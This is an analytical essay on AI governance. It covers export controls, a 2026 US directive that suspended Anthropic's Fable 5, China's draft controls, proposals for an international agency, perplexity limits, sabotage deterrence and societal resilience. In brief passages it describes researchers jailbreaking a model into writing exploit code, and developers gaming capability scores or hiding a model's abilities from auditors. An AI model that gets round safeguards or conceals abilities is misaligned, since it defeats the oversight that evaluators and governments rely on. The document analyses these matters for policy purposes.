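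Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes how developers are still getting better results through more efficient algorithms, better model designs and cheaper ways of running models. It argues that Chinese laboratories are adapting to their shortage of chips, and cites DeepSeek's competitive open-weight models. But it accepts that export controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, though Chinese rivals are finding workarounds. On this evidence, restricting chips affects who leads but does little to limit who eventually reaches a fixed level of capability.

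Someone who steals a model's weights can also give copies to everybody, which is not possible with a stolen bomb. Nuclear inspectors can lose track of a little uranium and still prevent most of the harm, but a single leak of weights may be enough to defeat the controls on a model, however well the chips are guarded.

### Objections and replies

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments could not enforce nonproliferation for long. Many organisations have published their complete code, data and training methods, a state can easily afford even the most expensive model, and a criminal can ignore a licensing rule. Supporters answer that imperfect controls can still be worth having. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that controls on the right chokepoints raise China's costs and slow its progress, which gives the United States time to tighten enforcement and put its own AI to use. This is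 a good argument for using chip controls to slow a rival, but it doesn't show that they can keep a capability from criminals once someone has published a model that has it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also call nonproliferation brittle, because one leak, one failure of safeguards or one cheaper way of training could undo it. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences. Hendrycks and colleagues reply with the "Swiss cheese model", in which each of several imperfect layers stops some of what the others miss. This is persuasive for a hosted model, where a harmful request has to get past every layer. For example, if three independent safeguards each stopped 90 per cent of such requests, one in a thousand would get through.

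The three parts of the programme don't work like the layers in the Swiss cheese model, because an attacker can choose which route to try. If each of the three routes has an independent 90 per cent chance of being closed, the chance that at least one is open is about 27 per cent. Chip controls provide some backup, since even stolen weights need hardware to run on. But the programme is more brittle than the model suggests, and its supporters would do better to accept this and fund other defences as well.

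A less obvious risk of controls is market concentration. If controls leave only a few suppliers, thousands of products will rely on the same models, and one flaw will expose them all. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also worry that only employees of the few permitted companies would have the deep access that safety research requires. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that their ban on open releases would start only at a dangerous level of ability, that verified researchers would get special access, and that they oppose both licensing for developers and a single government-led project. The ban's effect then depends largely on where the threshold is set. A general-purpose model tends to improve at many things together, so a threshold set for virology could also block the open release of the most useful models for every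 other purpose.

The last objection is that controls grow stricter as dangerous models become cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of controls to say whether they would accept approval for every new model, or limits on where AI researchers may go. Governments have overreached before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a bill from Senator Dianne Feinstein would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

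Hendrycks and colleagues would limit the controls, rejecting developer licences and a purge of foreign researchers. But the cost of building capable AI will fall regardless, putting the next government under pressure to go further. An expiry date on the controls would be a better safeguard, and would suit the supporters who, as Toner found, want only a year or two of delay.

Kapoor and Narayanan's three tests for an "extraordinary" intervention are more about legitimacy. If a measure acts on harm that nobody has yet seen, supporters can reply that waiting for proof means losing the chance to restrict a model's weights, because nobody can withdraw published weights after an attack. If it restricts people who aren't directly responsible, they can cite precedents from other dangerous industries, such as customer screening by DNA synthesis companies and strict liability for nuclear plants. Bypassing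 lawmakers is harder to justify, but the programme doesn't require it, because a legislature could debate and pass every rule in it. The case for an emergency order would be strongest if a newly released model gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

### The June 2026 directive

The order against Anthropic met all three tests but rested on little evidence. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called this the government's most significant step yet to restrict access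 to advanced AI.

The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for Americans too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies using a controlled model might also have to stop foreign employees from reaching it, even indirectly through internal tools or automated agents that send it requests. Lawyers call such access a "deemed export".

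Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested whether the Amazon technique had unlocked abilities that other models lacked. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. These results suggest that the government had blocked a product without removing the ability that worried it, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in them, and one easy exploit doesn't show that small models equal large ones.

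The partial reprieve for Mythos 5 on 26 June did not change the controls on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. When the controls ended on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

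Control over access was quick and complete, but very crude. The government wanted to exclude foreigners, but the only available method excluded everyone. Know-your-customer checks of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues propose would have allowed a narrower order, though with some loss of privacy and convenience for every user. An agreed way to judge jailbreaks might have prevented the order altogether. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because it takes an attacker little further than existing tools do.

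The threat did lead Anthropic to promise the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research, though some of this extended existing work. Those commitments may prove more useful than the ban. But cutting off access also gives foreign customers a reason to find a supplier that Washington can't block. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

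### Export controls once weights are public

Developers lose control of an open-weight model once they publish its weights. Khawam (2026) accepts this in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a September article for the legal site Lawfare, but argues that export controls can still work if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The main candidates are the hardware that models run on, the machines that make that hardware, and the companies that host models for others.

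Hardware is an obstacle to running the largest models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H100 chips, far more than a home computer has. But 20 chips is a small number for a data centre, and a group that couldn't buy them might rent them. Chip controls are therefore much better at limiting how many copies a hostile state runs at once than at stopping a criminal from running one.

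Controls may stay effective for longer further up the supply chain. Just Security argues that restrictions on advanced chipmaking equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays, but that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI because open models and the people who adapt them are spread around the world. Equipment restrictions affect future chips but don't affect model weights that are already public.

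Hosting companies are easier to find than individual users. Lawfare describes American proposals to make them liable for hosting Chinese models, and says sanctions are also under consideration. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Liability would probably change which models ordinary businesses use, but an attacker with a private copy wouldn't need a host that obeyed the rule.

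### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own, which would leave hosted access and published weights largely unrestricted. The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. It would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The Chinese journalist 荣智慧 (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that China would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and of large models trained on the country's "core data". It would restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software flaws.

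A large model's core technology would fall under the restrictions if it met any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The ranking condition moves with the frontier, while the other two are fixed numbers that more models will pass as computing gets cheaper.

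The controls would cover transfers of ownership, licences to use the technology abroad, and the installation of unpublished restricted models on foreign machines. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Beijing wants to prevent cases like that of Manus, a Chinese-developed AI agent. The company behind it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy the company for at least 2 billion dollars. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. A state can evidently exert a lot of control over a company that started in its territory, even after the company has moved abroad.

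The draft rules exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten, but its developer has published the full weights, so 荣智慧 expects the rules to have no real effect on it. The same goes for the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which both exceed 2 trillion parameters. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds 2 trillion, but it is closed and gets no exemption. AsiaOne reports that China promises "simplified licensing" for open-source exports, which suggests that some future open releases might still need permission.

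The draft therefore does much more to keep Chinese technology from foreign buyers than to prevent misuse. A criminal abroad could still download a top-ten model, although China's commerce ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims, and the ban on exporting malware generators fits that aim. Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, while the public consultation was to run until 15 November.

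Chinese officials have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to a July Reuters report cited by AsiaOne. If China did that and also stopped its developers from publishing their best weights, American restrictions would become considerably more effective, at least until someone else published a comparable model.

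## International agencies, treaties and deterrence

National controls on AI lose much of their value when developers in another country publish a comparable model. A limit that applied in every country with a capable developer would avoid this, and the heads of some AI companies now say they want one. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the United Nations Security Council. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that Altman said no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and called for global standards. President Trump rejected global governance, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). No international agency could do much without American consent, because several leading developers are American.

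### What an agency would have to do

The usual model for international oversight of AI is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. Member states declare what they hold, and inspectors visit, measure the material, and install seals and cameras. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and tries to notice in time if that much goes missing. Its governing board can report a state that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

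An AI agency would need an equivalent of each step. It would need a measurable limit, and declarations of chips, data centres and large training runs. Inspectors would need access to check the declarations and a way to find undeclared projects. The agency would also need a penalty that a powerful state would want to avoid. The IAEA relies on the Security Council to impose sanctions, which would not work against the United States or China because either can veto them.

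### Inspectors, a joint laboratory or a halt

In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI published "Governance of superintelligence", a short post about AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They wanted an agency like the IAEA to oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They suggested that tracking computing power and energy use would help find these projects.

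Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the IAEA as a guide, but the plan he published in July 2026 starts with the United States. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. The new body would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help test models for national security risks, and a model that met the standard would earn a "frontier" label, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Hassabis discussed the idea with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In August he gave up the daily running of DeepMind and, as Cyprus Mail's *From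 Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026) reports, is using the move to press for independent oversight.

Hassabis has compared the proposed body to the IAEA when talking to peers, but the resemblance is loose. A US-led body could have real power over American developers and still be unable to inspect a Chinese data centre. It would be much easier to set up than an international inspectorate, and it might later become the American half of one.

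OpenAI's 2023 post also raised the possibility that governments could set up a single project and fold many existing efforts into it. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states share its accelerators. Scientists from every member state would work on the same systems, so members would need fewer inspections to know what the laboratory was doing, though they would still have to check that no member ran a separate project at home. Sharing is easier at CERN because finding a new particle gives no member a military lead. Members of an AI laboratory would have to share what may be the most valuable technology any of them has, and a spy inside the laboratory could steal all of it.

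Others want states to stop building towards superintelligence. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training, track chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. The institute accepted that the political will for this did not yet exist.

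Without the ban on research, a fixed cap on training would weaken every year, because better methods would get more out of the same computing power. If the states instead lowered the cap each year to keep capability constant, the better methods would accumulate unused, and whoever first broke the agreement could use them to leap ahead. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this an overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, and point out that the unused methods could also leak or be stolen, which would speed up developers outside the agreement.

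Each of these plans depends on a different judgement about what rules can do:

| Proposal | How members would detect cheating | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate on the IAEA model | Inspections, plus tracking of chips and electricity | Dangerous projects need a few large, visible sites, and rival states fear the outcome enough to admit inspectors |
| Hassabis's standards body | Tests before release | American companies keep the lead, or foreign governments join later |
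| Joint laboratory | Shared staff, plus inspections for rival projects at home | States will pool a technology that gives them military and economic power |
| Halt to superintelligence | Inspections of hardware and monitoring of research | States can limit ideas as well as machines, for as long as safety takes |

A government could reasonably believe the first row's conditions for the next few years and reject the last row's entirely.

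### The case against the nuclear model

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue against comparing AI with nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Their first argument is that people use AI far more widely than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is in weapons. AI is useful in nearly every sector, mostly for purposes unrelated to weapons, so controls on it would restrict far more civilian activity.

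Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which shares material for power stations and withholds it from states that want bombs. A cartel only works if its members control something that nobody else can get without them, and AI has no equivalent of plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, since one company in Taiwan makes most of them, using machines from one company in the Netherlands. But smugglers have already moved large numbers of these chips to China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually. Better algorithms also reduce the need for the best chips.

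Finally, they argue that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees, so an AI agency would have no obvious threshold to enforce. And if open models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, there is no small set of companies or machines to monitor.

These objections are serious for any plan to keep a fixed level of ability from spreading, but less so for an agency that monitors only the frontier. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make its value all-or-nothing after all. They call the concept ambiguous and unproven, but it is the case that OpenAI's 2023 post and the draft treaty address. An agency that had to work for only five or ten years could also rely on a chokepoint that will eventually disappear.

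Another reply is that inspectors could look at companies instead of materials. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, also published by AI Frontiers, argues that the United States and China could make a slowdown cheat-proof without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. Auditors would see methods as well as machines, which would partly answer the objection about algorithms. But a rival's auditors would also see a company's most valuable secrets, and they wouldn't find a project hidden outside the companies.

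Horowitz and Kahn would rather upgrade existing institutions, and their models include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Aviation standards work well partly because every airline wants its aircraft to land abroad, so few states have a reason to cheat. The FDA is a more surprising choice, because it can keep a drug off the market until the maker has shown it is safe. A similar rule for AI would be a strong restriction, close to what Hassabis wants. Horowitz and Kahn make a much stronger case that the world can't contain AI than that nobody should license it.

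### Whether anyone can measure the limit

An inspectorate could most easily set its limit in computing power, because chips and electricity are visible from outside. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to OpenAI's proposal for a better yardstick, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. An agency with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, a figure in China's draft export controls, would have missed those models. Kaplan also reports that outsiders have typically guessed too high.

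OpenAI's chief scientist had made that proposal on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, which is training a model to predict a very large body of data. He would therefore measure how good the prediction is. As a model reads a text it has not seen before, it gives a probability *p* to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). For a text of *N* tokens:

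loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over the tokens that actually came next

perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>

Pachocki suggests that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when predicting tokens, so lower scores are better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, which makes it as uncertain as someone guessing the roll of an eight-sided die.

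On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this part of a broader plan. OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

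Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but sees three problems with using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss covers only pre-training. Developers then improve the model through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the figures he uses, which put OpenAI's models on a general capability index:

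| Comparison | Pre-training loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while letting through o3, the more capable model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, finds in OpenAI's published data that pre-training scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in that time therefore came from other stages, and a limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have slowed very little of that progress. Pre-training has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, which makes a limit on pre-training more useful now than it would have been in 2024.

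Kaplan's second problem is that a company could make its score worse without making its model weaker. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a developer builds an excellent model that can never produce the letter Z. The model gives a probability of zero to any token containing a Z. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, one such token in the test makes the perplexity infinite, which is the worst possible score. Any auditor would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones, somebody would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. Even honest scores are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens in different ways. Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could solve most of these problems with a shared test.

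The third problem is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also warns that companies could use the time to find better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*), which would be another example of the overhang.

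Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear but harder for an outsider to check, since estimating how much AI speeds up a company's research depends largely on that company's own records. Larsen and colleagues would still accept a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party enforced it, because a flawed standard could improve over time. They prefer other ways of slowing down, and warn that existing base models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

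The exchange is encouraging for cooperation between willing companies, since two rivals published sensitive data within a fortnight of each other and broadly agreed on what was wrong with the measure. It gives less reason for optimism about hostile states. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but outsiders would need the government's permission to measure the perplexity of the model inside.

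### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't expect states to grant it. They see little hope in voluntary pauses while governments regard AI as a route to military dominance, and they expect a treaty without verification to fail because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. But they also think large AI projects are easy to damage. This leads them to a strategy distinct from both restriction by agreement and defence against AI that has already spread. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" that deters nuclear war.

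On this reasoning, a government whose rival was close to superintelligence would fear two outcomes. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everybody, or keep control and gain overwhelming power. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, for example, sensors that reveal every nuclear submarine, or missile defences that make retaliation impossible. Since both outcomes threaten the government's survival, it has reason to stop the project first, by corrupting a training run through a cyberattack or, in the worst case, bombing the data centre. If every major power can do this to the others, a bid for dominance will probably fail, and a government that understands this shouldn't make one. This deterrence doesn't require a treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly this position.

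It seems contradictory to say that states can't see enough to verify a treaty but can see enough to sabotage a project. Part of the explanation is that verification requires confidence that no secret project exists anywhere, whereas a saboteur only has to find one. But deterrence works only if the government starting a project expects saboteurs to find it, and that requires nearly as much coverage as verifying a treaty.

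An invented example shows how reliable sabotage must be to deter a government. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and would lose 20 if a rival disabled its project. If *q* is the chance that the rival succeeds, going ahead is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, which is positive until *q* reaches about 83 per cent. A rival with a 90 per cent chance of noticing the project in time and a 90 per cent chance of then disabling it would succeed 81 per cent of the time, so the government would still go ahead. Deterrence would be easier if the government stood to lose more from sabotage, for example because it feared a wider war, but the rival would then have reason to fear that war too.

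Monitoring rivals' AI projects is also likely to get harder. Spies can count chips and measure power use, but o1 gained its advantage over GPT-4o in a later stage of training that a pre-training score doesn't capture, and Kaplan reports that outsiders overestimated the computing power behind Claude. A state could easily mistake a rival's routine project for a dangerous one, or miss a dangerous one. Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly. If the decisive advance is a better method, destroying a data centre won't remove the researchers who know it or any copy of the weights held elsewhere.

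The other main objection is that sabotage could start a war. Nuclear retaliation answers an attack that everybody can see, whereas a government practising MAIM would have to strike first, against something that might become dangerous, on evidence that might be wrong. The target might also run ordinary businesses, and its owner might have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that fear of a rising rival can affect people's judgement, and cite Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, who contemplated preventive war against the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

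They propose to reduce the danger by agreeing in advance which acts would bring which responses, putting data centres far from cities, and making the centres more transparent. They describe preparing a cyberattack on a data centre as a well-defined technical problem, but setting the threshold for an attack, signalling intentions and watching rival projects as open-ended ones. That seems right, and it means MAIM's stability depends on the problems that remain unsolved.

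If rivals agreed on thresholds and opened their data centres to observation, they would already have much of what an inspectorate needs. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) may therefore be more useful as a penalty for breaking a treaty, which would otherwise lack one, than as a substitute for a treaty. The threat of sabotage could give the United States and China a reason to admit inspectors, since each would prefer an inspection to an attack. But the same threat could lead them to bury their data centres and hide their projects, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

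### Where rivals' interests overlap

MAIM can't deter a terrorist group that downloads a model, because the group has no large data centre to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all states, even rivals, have an interest in keeping dangerous AI from such groups. An agreement about terrorists and criminals would be easier to keep than a limit on frontier AI, because neither the United States nor China would have to fall behind the other, and each already wants to stop attacks on its own territory. They could warn each other about stolen weights and smuggled chips, or require similar checks on customers who ask for help with dangerous biology, without inspecting each other's laboratories.

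*OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its proposed international standards in September after talks between the two governments. But their interests overlap less on open-weight models. Preventing misuse is a stated aim of China's draft export controls, yet they exempt published weights, which help Chinese companies win users abroad. A government may also tolerate hackers who attack only its rivals. The easiest agreement would cover acts that both governments already want to prevent, such as a terrorist group making a pathogen, and would leave out the models they want to sell.

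## Resilience to AI that spreads

Any agreement that suits both Washington and Beijing is likely to leave open-weight models in circulation, and those models are not far behind the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A country that can't keep such models from hostile users has to reduce the harm those users can do.

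*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to plan for AI that spreads. It calls defensive measures "adaptation", as in climate policy, where mitigation means cutting emissions and adaptation means preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

Like Toner, they expect control to get harder as costs fall. By one estimate, training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million worth of computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models, each with more computing power than GPT-3 had used. A rule to contain that level of ability would already have had to cover all of them.

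### From a capability to its impact

Bernardi and colleagues describe five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. In their example, a criminal uses a model to write fraudulent emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when one email gives the criminal access to the company's files. The wider impact follows if a foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon.

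Adaptation covers the last three steps. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive, for instance by keeping staff contact details off the internet. Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, through staff training or tighter limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy reduces the damage after an attempt succeeds. For instance, the company could keep some false documents on its servers so that a buyer of stolen files wouldn't know which to trust. Punishment counts as avoidance even though it comes after the crime, because its main purpose is to deter.

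The same steps apply to an engineered disease:

| Step | In this example | What could interrupt it | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that could help a novice with dangerous biology | Removing that knowledge from the model | AI developers |
| Diffusion | The model becomes widely available | Staged release, checks on users | AI developers, governments |
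| Use | Somebody tries to prepare an attack with its help | Screening of DNA orders and customers, tracking of dangerous materials | DNA suppliers, laboratories, police |
| Initial harm | The first people are exposed | Protective equipment | Employers, hospitals |
| Impact | The disease spreads | Detection, quarantine, treatments, vaccines | Health agencies, drug makers, regulators, the public |

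If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can reverse the first two steps, but the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who is ordering it. A customer refused by one company can try another, so screening is only as good as the least careful supplier. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan propose that trusted experts test such controls by trying to get around them.

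If screening fails and people fall ill, fast detection is very important. Suppose cases double every four days. A monitoring network that detects the outbreak twelve days sooner does so three doublings earlier, so doctors start with an eighth as many cases.

Protective equipment and quarantine slow the spread. If each case infects three others, a single case leads to about 59,000 new ones in the tenth round of infection. Measures that prevent 70 per cent of infections bring the average down to 0.9 others per case, and the outbreak dies out. If the measures prevent only 60 per cent, the average is 1.2 and the outbreak still grows, but the tenth round has only about six new cases, which gives researchers time to produce a vaccine. Defences can therefore be well worth having even when they don't stop an epidemic by themselves.

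The Swiss cheese model fits these defences well, because a successful attack has to get past all of them. If screening stopped 80 per cent of attempts and the public health response contained 80 per cent of the rest, one attempt in 25 would become an epidemic. The real figure would probably be higher, because an attacker skilled enough to evade screening is also more likely to choose a pathogen that is hard to detect or treat.

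### Surviving a wrong forecast

Many of these measures would be useful even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. Hospitals can use the same masks and monitoring networks against a natural epidemic or a laboratory accident. Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience largely for this reason, and because it spreads defences across society. They think a single leak or cheaper training method could undo nonproliferation, but it wouldn't disable every hospital, DNA supplier and vaccine factory.

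Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, go further and argue that people and institutions can build resilience without listing possible failures in advance, by learning to absorb and recover from surprises. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, expresses less confidence. It calls resilience necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult, but identifies preparing for unknown incidents as the main challenge in building it.

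Which of them is right depends on the measure. Spare hospital beds help in many emergencies, while a stockpiled vaccine may work against only one disease. General preparations protect better against surprises, but they cost money every year and look wasteful when nothing happens, which makes them easy to cut.

Resilience measures may work almost as well when a forecast is wrong about where an attack will come from, but they can fail when it is wrong about the attack's size or date. A hospital ready for twice its usual number of patients may be overwhelmed by ten times as many, and a vaccine factory due to open in 2030 is no use in 2028.

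Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeatedly assess AI's risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they work. They use "resilience" more narrowly than usual, to mean the capacity to run this cycle well. The cycle can be very slow, as with smoking, where societies took decades to act after the dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage may be permanent.

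### When the state is weak

The table also shows why resilience is hard to organise. Restricting a hosted model may take one agency and one company, but even this one biological example involves police, hospitals, health agencies, drug regulators and several industries. Somebody also has to build early warning systems and get information quickly to the people who need it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at this kind of work, and they blame decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures. People who disagree about AI support some of the same policies, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action even on these.

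A government too weak to restrict AI may also be too weak to adapt to it. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which would help with other technologies too. That is a sensible long-term aim, but it doesn't help much if dangerous models arrive before governments improve.

Restricting AI and building resilience to it require different abilities. To restrict AI, a government has to find hidden data centres or stop downloads, often abroad and against people trying to evade it. To build resilience, it mostly has to do routine work well for many years, such as checking backup generators, which hospitals have no reason to hide. A government can be much better at one than the other. Australia isn't a leading AI developer and can do very little about who trains dangerous models elsewhere, however good its civil service is, but it can buy more antibiotics.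 For most countries, resilience may be the main strategy available. The United States is unusual in having several leading AI companies within its jurisdiction, which makes restriction easier and more tempting.

Resilience can also succeed in part. If half of a country's hospitals prepare, their patients benefit even if the other half do nothing. But partial preparation helps less where services depend on one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, gives the example of Hurricane Sandy in New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

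Private organisations can build some of this resilience, but probably not enough. A company that pays for better disease monitoring protects everybody, including competitors who paid nothing, so each company has an incentive to spend too little. Governments can change this incentive with tax credits or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product, such as a vaccine, before it exists. They can also use liability law to make AI companies pay for more of the harm their products contribute to. All of these measures need a functioning state, although promising to buy a vaccine takes much less administration than running a laboratory.

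Simons and colleagues report that technology companies have used "resilience" in promotional material and in arguments against regulation. Critics can also fairly object that such talk makes AI's spread seem inevitable and leaves everyone else to adjust. Simons and colleagues respond by assessing the companies themselves. A company that installs AI agents in a power grid makes society more vulnerable to their failure, but it can offset some of the risk by giving operators good tools for noticing and correcting mistakes. Simons and colleagues tried their indicators on Microsoft's public documents. These are a start, but what a company does may differ from what it publishes about itself.

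### How much resilience exists

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure a country's readiness. They sort indicators into three groups:

- **Vulnerability** covers conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as overcrowded hospitals or an ineffective government.
- **Coping capacity** is what helps in the immediate aftermath, including emergency services and stocks of medicine.
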